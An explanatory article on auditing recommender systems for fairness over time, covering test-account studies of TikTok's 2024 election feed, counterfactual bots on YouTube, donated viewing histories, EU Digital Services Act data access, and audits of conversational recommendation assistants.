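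OCEF's intervals rely on the assumption that each response depends only on whose policy supplied the recommendation, not on what Ana saw earlier. If every recommendation changes Ana's tastes, there is no fixed utility for the intervals to contain, and collecting more responses will not help. The system also changes if it learns from Ana's responses to Ben's recommendations. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) includes this feedback loop in its causal model. An operator could prevent the loop by keeping audit responses out of the training data, but earlier recommendations could still affect Ana's later responses.

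To measure lasting effects, an auditor could randomly assign similar users to different policies for several months. This would show how the policies affect such users on average, but not whether Ana herself would be better off under another policy, because she can experience only one of them during that time. It would also expose some users to worse recommendations for much longer than OCEF's loss limit might allow. In AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022), Do said that OCEF still needed to account for complex changes in users' behaviour during an audit.

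## Auditing from outside: test accounts, donated histories and European data access

Do and colleagues' envy audit and Guidehouse's checks on Meta both depend on the platform's cooperation. Outsiders without it have three main ways to study how a recommender treats people over time. They can run *test accounts*, automated accounts that behave like a chosen kind of user. They can collect viewing records from real people. In the European Union, they can also request a platform's internal data under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

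### Twenty-one phones a week

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used test accounts to study TikTok for 27 weeks around the election campaign. TikTok's For You feed plays one recommended video after another, so users have less control over what comes next than on YouTube.

Each week, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones. Nine accounts posed as Democrats and nine as Republicans, with three of each in New York, Texas and Georgia. Another three in Georgia had no political leaning. False GPS positions and private servers made the phones appear to be in the right state. A run lasted one week:

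1. **Training.** The account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, for a minute each, and then rested for a day. The three neutral accounts skipped this step.
2. **Recommendations.** For six days, the account watched ten videos from the For You feed for up to ten seconds each, paused for an hour and started again.
3. **Reset.** The researchers wiped the phone and created a new account.

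Three language models then used the videos' transcripts to label whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. On a sample of 500 transcripts, the models' majority label for party stance matched the majority label from three students 95.7% of the time.

The researchers compared Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, over the same number of recommendations. Of 567 runs, 323 were usable. TikTok suspended some accounts as bots, and the Texas phones lost their internet connection for weeks in July and August.

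Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, gives 11.5% for the first figure. Much of the difference came from attack videos. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's write-up, reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones 5.8% of the time.

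### Other explanations for the skew

To test whether Republican videos were recommended more because they were more popular, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models that chose videos by likes, comments, shares, followers and similar measures. Across all recommendations, the Republican share of political videos was about 20 percentage points higher than the Democratic share. Every model predicted a much smaller Republican lead, and most predicted a Democratic one. But the models could choose only from videos the researchers had collected, because outsiders have no record of the videos TikTok considered and did not show.

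TikTok could also rely on a measure that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch. The researchers calculated that such a measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares do together. They consider this unlikely. However, the multiple is large partly because those four measures explained only 5.7% of the gap.

The researchers also checked whether Democrats watch Republican videos more often than Republicans watch Democratic ones, which could explain the imbalance. They found no such pattern in samples of up to 200 comments per video. After they adjusted for the comments, Democratic accounts were still 2.8 times as likely to receive a video from the opposing side. Comments are an imperfect guide to viewing, though, since many viewers never write one.

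The training also differed. Republican accounts watched fewer training videos, an average of 317 in Georgia compared with 377 for Democratic accounts, because some Republican channels had published little. The researchers adjusted for this but found it harder to match the kinds of channel. Republican training channels more often belonged to independent creators and Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok may have responded partly to video style rather than party.

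The team says it cannot tell whether the skew comes from deliberate design or from how the system responds to its videos and users. Whether the skew is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. The study tests whether TikTok treats mirror-image accounts alike. To judge whether exposure matches relevance, researchers would also need to know what real Democrats and Republicans want to watch. In a survey of about 1,000 TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were seeing more content from their own side. This fits the test results, but the survey answers reflect what people noticed and remembered.

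### One-week accounts in a 27-week campaign

Because each account lasted a week, the study recorded hundreds of short sequences but no long ones. Within a run, political content jumped after training and then declined, though it stayed above the level for untrained accounts. Over the campaign, both parties' accounts received increasingly one-sided content. That trend cannot come from an account's growing history, because every account was new. It must come from changes in the available videos, other users' behaviour or TikTok's system. The supply of videos did change, since Donald Trump joined TikTok in June and Kamala Harris in July.

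*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) follows each account for longer. The account watches 25 videos on one side of a topic, waits a day, and then uses the For You feed for an hour a day over 15 days. After one or two seconds, it skips any video that doesn't match its interest. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched every recommended video for ten seconds, so a Democratic account never signalled dislike of an attack on Democrats. A real user who swiped such videos away might soon have seen fewer of them.

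Real users can also press "Not Interested", which the accounts in the election study never did. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's user controls, notes that some users say the button doesn't stop similar videos from appearing. If they are right, leaving the button out of the test accounts' script makes little difference.

The training method also matters. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts searched for partisan channels, which gives TikTok more information about a user's interests than watching does. Afterward, 45% of the videos shown to left-leaning accounts were left-leaning, and 41% of those shown to right-leaning accounts were right-leaning. These figures show no Republican advantage, but they do not contradict the election study. The researchers gave some accounts extra days of training until they passed a test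 of political leaning, and dropped three of the 20 accounts because they never passed. This is a suitable way to produce clearly partisan accounts, but it removes some of the differences that a fairness audit should measure.

### What scripted accounts miss about real people

A test account shows what happens to someone who follows a script. To measure the recommender's effect, an auditor also needs to know what a similar person would have watched otherwise. Suppose an account is trained on a real person's viewing history, then always plays the top recommendation and sees 20 partisan videos out of 60. That count alone doesn't show that the recommender promotes partisanship. If the person went on to watch 30 partisan videos out of 60, following the recommender would have reduced partisan viewing.

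In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with real viewing histories. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: always play the first video in the sidebar, pick a sidebar video at random, or pick a homepage video at random. The researchers used 125 histories and repeated most of the tests, because YouTube can give different recommendations to accounts with identical histories.

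On average, the rule-following accounts watched less partisan content than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. Auditors who used only rule-following accounts could therefore have blamed the recommender for content that these users more often sought out themselves.

However, the comparison doesn't fully separate people's preferences from the system's influence. The researchers attribute the difference between what a person watched and what the rule-following account watched to the person's own preference, but that person may also have clicked on YouTube's recommendations or developed a taste through earlier ones. The test measures the effect of following recommendations from a given moment and doesn't capture the effect of years of exposure to them.

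A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a person's interests change. Accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from the history of someone who favoured far-right channels, then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly after the longer history, and it still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. An audit of the sidebar alone would therefore overstate how quickly YouTube as a whole adjusts.

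To save time, the accounts watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this changed the results much, but they could not rule it out. If a recommender discounts old clicks by the day rather than by the number of videos, a compressed test would make its memory seem longer than it is.

### Records from real people

In a *data donation* study, users give researchers a copy of their own activity records. Researchers can also recruit a panel and record what its members do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took their histories from a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which tracked members' website visits on desktop computers from October 2021 to December 2022. The members did not donate their own files, but the sample has a problem that donation studies share.

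| Stage of selection | People |
|---|---|
| Panel members | 87,988 |
| Watched at least one YouTube video | 48,026 |
| Watched at least 140 videos | 4,583 |
| Supplied a history heavy in far-right videos | 90 |

Nielsen designed the panel to represent the US population, but only 90 of its members were the kind of people the researchers most wanted to study. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that such people are also unlikely to volunteer for experiments or surveys. The panel left out viewing on phones, which may differ from the viewing it recorded.

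Relying on volunteers makes the problem worse when people's willingness to take part depends on how well the system serves them. Suppose a recommender serves 2% of its users badly, and those users are half as likely as others to donate their records. Among 350 donors, an auditor would expect to find three or four badly served users instead of seven. People who left because of poor recommendations might not appear at all, as in De Pasquale and colleagues' example of a shrinking group.

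The panel records show which videos people opened, but not which ones YouTube offered. If nobody in the panel opened a creator's videos, the auditor cannot tell whether viewers ignored them or were never offered them. This gap is smaller on TikTok, where the feed plays each recommendation automatically, so a complete viewing history comes close to a list of what the system showed.

Even complete histories are of little use for studying fairness to small creators. If a creator receives 10,000 views from a platform's ten million users, a random sample of 350 users would contain, on average, about a third of one view. Donated histories are much better suited to studying what users receive than what providers receive.

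### What European law requires

Only the platform holds records of every user and every provider. The DSA, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives regulators and some researchers a right to see some of these records. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. These services must assess the *systemic risks* they create, reduce those risks and undergo independent audits (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health. The assessments and audits take place every year. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

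The law does not say how equal exposure must be or over what period to measure it. An auditor can check whether a platform assessed the risk of discrimination and took reasonable steps, but has no numerical limits to apply, such as the 5% and 10% limits in Meta's housing settlement. Two platforms could therefore both pass while using different measures and time periods.

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) cites earlier research warning that the auditors' independence remains unclear. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), itself an audit of advertising on TikTok, proposes test accounts as an independent check on the official audit reports. It notes that such tests often use oversimplified users and focus on a few platforms, the English language and Western countries, especially the United States.

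A company can report the same problem every year without solving it. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The case concerns scams, not unequal exposure, but annual reports on fairness could fail in the same way.

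For researchers, the important part of the law is Article 40. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, describes two routes:

- **Public data.** Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for data such as public posts.
- **Restricted data.** Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator, called a *Digital Services Coordinator*. If it approves them, it requests the data from the platform on their behalf.

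The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, lists personalized recommendation histories among the restricted data that researchers could request. An auditor could use these histories to follow the same users over time without recruiting them.

The restricted route became usable only when a *delegated act*, a set of detailed rules, took effect on October 29, 2025. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported that the rules cover data about how platforms' recommendations and algorithms work. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains that they also set out what information platforms and regulators must publish to help researchers make requests. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the platform can ask the regulator to amend a request after it is approved, and a disagreement can go to mediation before any data is shared.

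Researchers can use this route only to study systemic risks in the EU. Ibrahim and colleagues could not have used it to obtain TikTok's records on American voters, even if it had existed in 2024.

### Requests, refusals and fines

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a research team that applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team received an answer on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days, a wait more than half as long as the entire TikTok election study. The application had failed on five of seven conditions. Among other things, the regulator found that the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or sufficiently shown its independence from commercial interests.

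Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access, although a Commission official said the process was improving. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a September 16 conference talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller described several rounds of questions from regulators and still no approvals.

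Some delay is understandable in a new system that handles sensitive records, but other obstacles would remain even if regulators worked faster. Researchers have to specify the data they want, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that they may not know enough about a platform's internal records to do so. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to get through the data access application.

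The law also leaves the word "data" undefined. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by interpreting "data" as aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. Aggregation can remove all the evidence a sequence audit needs, since AAAABBBB and ABABABAB have the same totals.

The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more visibly. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaches of its transparency duties, which included failing to give researchers access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply. X is still contesting the fine, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine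 on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* describes a larger fine of €550 million in July 2026, but AliExpress received it for failing to keep unsafe, prohibited and counterfeit products off its site, not for restricting access to data.

### The records a sequence audit needs

An auditor needs five kinds of record to check fairness over a sequence. The last column of the table shows what a platform could provide if a regulator approved a request and the platform had kept the data.

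| Record | Test accounts | Donated or panel histories | Platform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered log of what users saw | Yes, for those accounts | Often only what users opened | Yes |
| Stable identifiers | Yes, while the account survives | Yes, while the person takes part | Yes, if privacy rules allow |
| Model version behind each list | No | No | Yes |
| Group labels | Chosen for users, estimated for items | From surveys | Partly |
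| Lists and items that users never saw | No | No | Only if stored or reproducible |

An ordered log has to include each item's position and the time it appeared, as well as items that users ignored.

*Stable identifiers* allow an auditor to link each user's recommendations from one day to the next. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 job seekers see no well-paid jobs each day. They could be the same 100 people every day, who would then never see such jobs, or the group could rotate so that everyone misses out about three days a month. An auditor couldn't tell these cases apart if the platform replaced users' identifiers every night to protect their privacy. The platform could instead keep each identifier for the length of the audit and protect privacy by letting researchers analyse the records only on a secure computer.

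Knowing which model version was running helps auditors explain why recommendations changed. When content on TikTok became more one-sided during the campaign, Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell how much of the change came from new videos and how much from new software. Release dates would help but might not be enough, because platforms often test several versions at once on different users. The log therefore needs to record the version that produced each list of recommendations.

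Even the platform may not know its users' race or its creators' politics, and outsiders usually have to estimate these group labels. In the TikTok study, only 22.8% of the distinct videos had transcripts that the language models could read. The researchers found a similar political balance in a large sample of videos without transcripts, but their labels still missed messages in images, music and tone of voice.

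Lists that users never saw are the hardest data to get. To judge whether a creator received a fair share of exposure, an auditor needs to know when the creator's items were eligible but others were shown instead. Judging whether another ranking would have been fairer requires knowing what it would have shown. A platform could store the leading candidates and their scores for a random sample of visits, which would take far less space than storing every candidate for every visit.

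Platforms' own experiments could fill part of this gap. In an *A/B test*, a platform shows different versions of its system to randomly chosen groups of users, so the records show how people responded to an alternative. Weller said that researchers had asked for access to such data. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer a recommender that does not use profiling. An auditor could switch a test account between the two feeds to see what personalization changes, but the feed without profiling is only one of many possible alternatives and may not be fair.

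### When the system changes during the audit

Ibrahim and colleagues compared Democratic and Republican accounts in the same week, so a platform update that affected both in the same way would not create a gap between them. Such an update could still create a difference between one week's results and another's.

An auditor who wants to know how an account's age affects its recommendations could start new accounts every week and keep some old ones. Suppose new accounts receive 20% political videos in week 1 and 30% in week 10, while accounts started in week 1 receive 45% in week 10. The rise from 20% to 30% reflects changes on the platform, because both figures come from new accounts. The remaining 15 points reflect the older accounts' history, provided those changes did not affect old and new accounts differently. An auditor who kept only the old accounts would attribute the whole 25-point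 rise to their history. Anyone who tests for a gap each week also has to control the false alarms that repeated testing produces.

But long-lived accounts are hard to maintain. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue past the inauguration in January, but they had to stop because TikTok strengthened its bot detection after November 11, 2024. As a result, nobody can use their method to check whether the skew outlasted the campaign.

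Some changes also make earlier findings impossible to repeat. YouTube altered its recommender in 2019 and claimed large reductions in viewing of borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not test whether the change explains why their results differ from earlier accusations, because nobody outside the company can recreate the old system. Their findings apply only to the period after the change. If platforms had to preserve old versions for a few years, auditors could run the same histories through the old and new versions.

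### Assistants that recommend in conversation

A chatbot that helps people choose a hotel or a film may ask questions and make suggestions over several turns, revising them when users object. The order of turns then affects exposure in much the same way as position in a ranked list. Suppose a chatbot suggests one hotel per turn, and 60% of the users who see each suggestion accept it and stop. All users see the first suggestion, 40% see the second, 16% the third and 6.4% the fourth. If independent hotels usually come fourth, they get very little exposure, even though a search of the full transcripts would show that the chatbot does recommend them.

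An auditor would also have to record how an assistant describes each option and check whether the description is accurate. An assistant could name two hotels in every conversation but call one "a reliable favourite" and the other "cheaper, with mixed reviews". Counting mentions would show equal exposure, even though the descriptions would steer users towards the first hotel.

A fixed script soon fails here, because the assistant's next question depends on the user's last answer. If users can give any of three answers at each of five turns, there are 243 possible paths. Repeating each path 30 times, to allow for randomness in the assistant's replies, would take 7,290 conversations for one opening request. An auditor could use another language model to play the user, but a gap between two groups might then come from how that model plays them.

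An auditor could adapt Hosseinmardi and colleagues' design into a more controlled test by replaying one real conversation up to a chosen turn in many fresh sessions. The auditor would vary a single detail between sessions, such as the user's age, and compare the suggestions that follow. Differences could then be attributed to that detail. The auditor would need to switch off any memory of earlier conversations or give every session the same memory. The test would also need to be repeated at later turns to see whether a small difference grows.

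Besides the visible conversation, the platform's log should include the model version, the operator's hidden instructions, any stored memories and the options the assistant found but did not mention. Such records are harder to anonymize than a list of videos, because people tell assistants about their health, money and families in their own words.

European researchers now have a legal basis for requesting some of this material. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services, classifying it as a search engine. According to Bruns's summary of Weller's talk, the Commission chose this category because ChatGPT includes search functions and the DSA has no separate category for large AI services.
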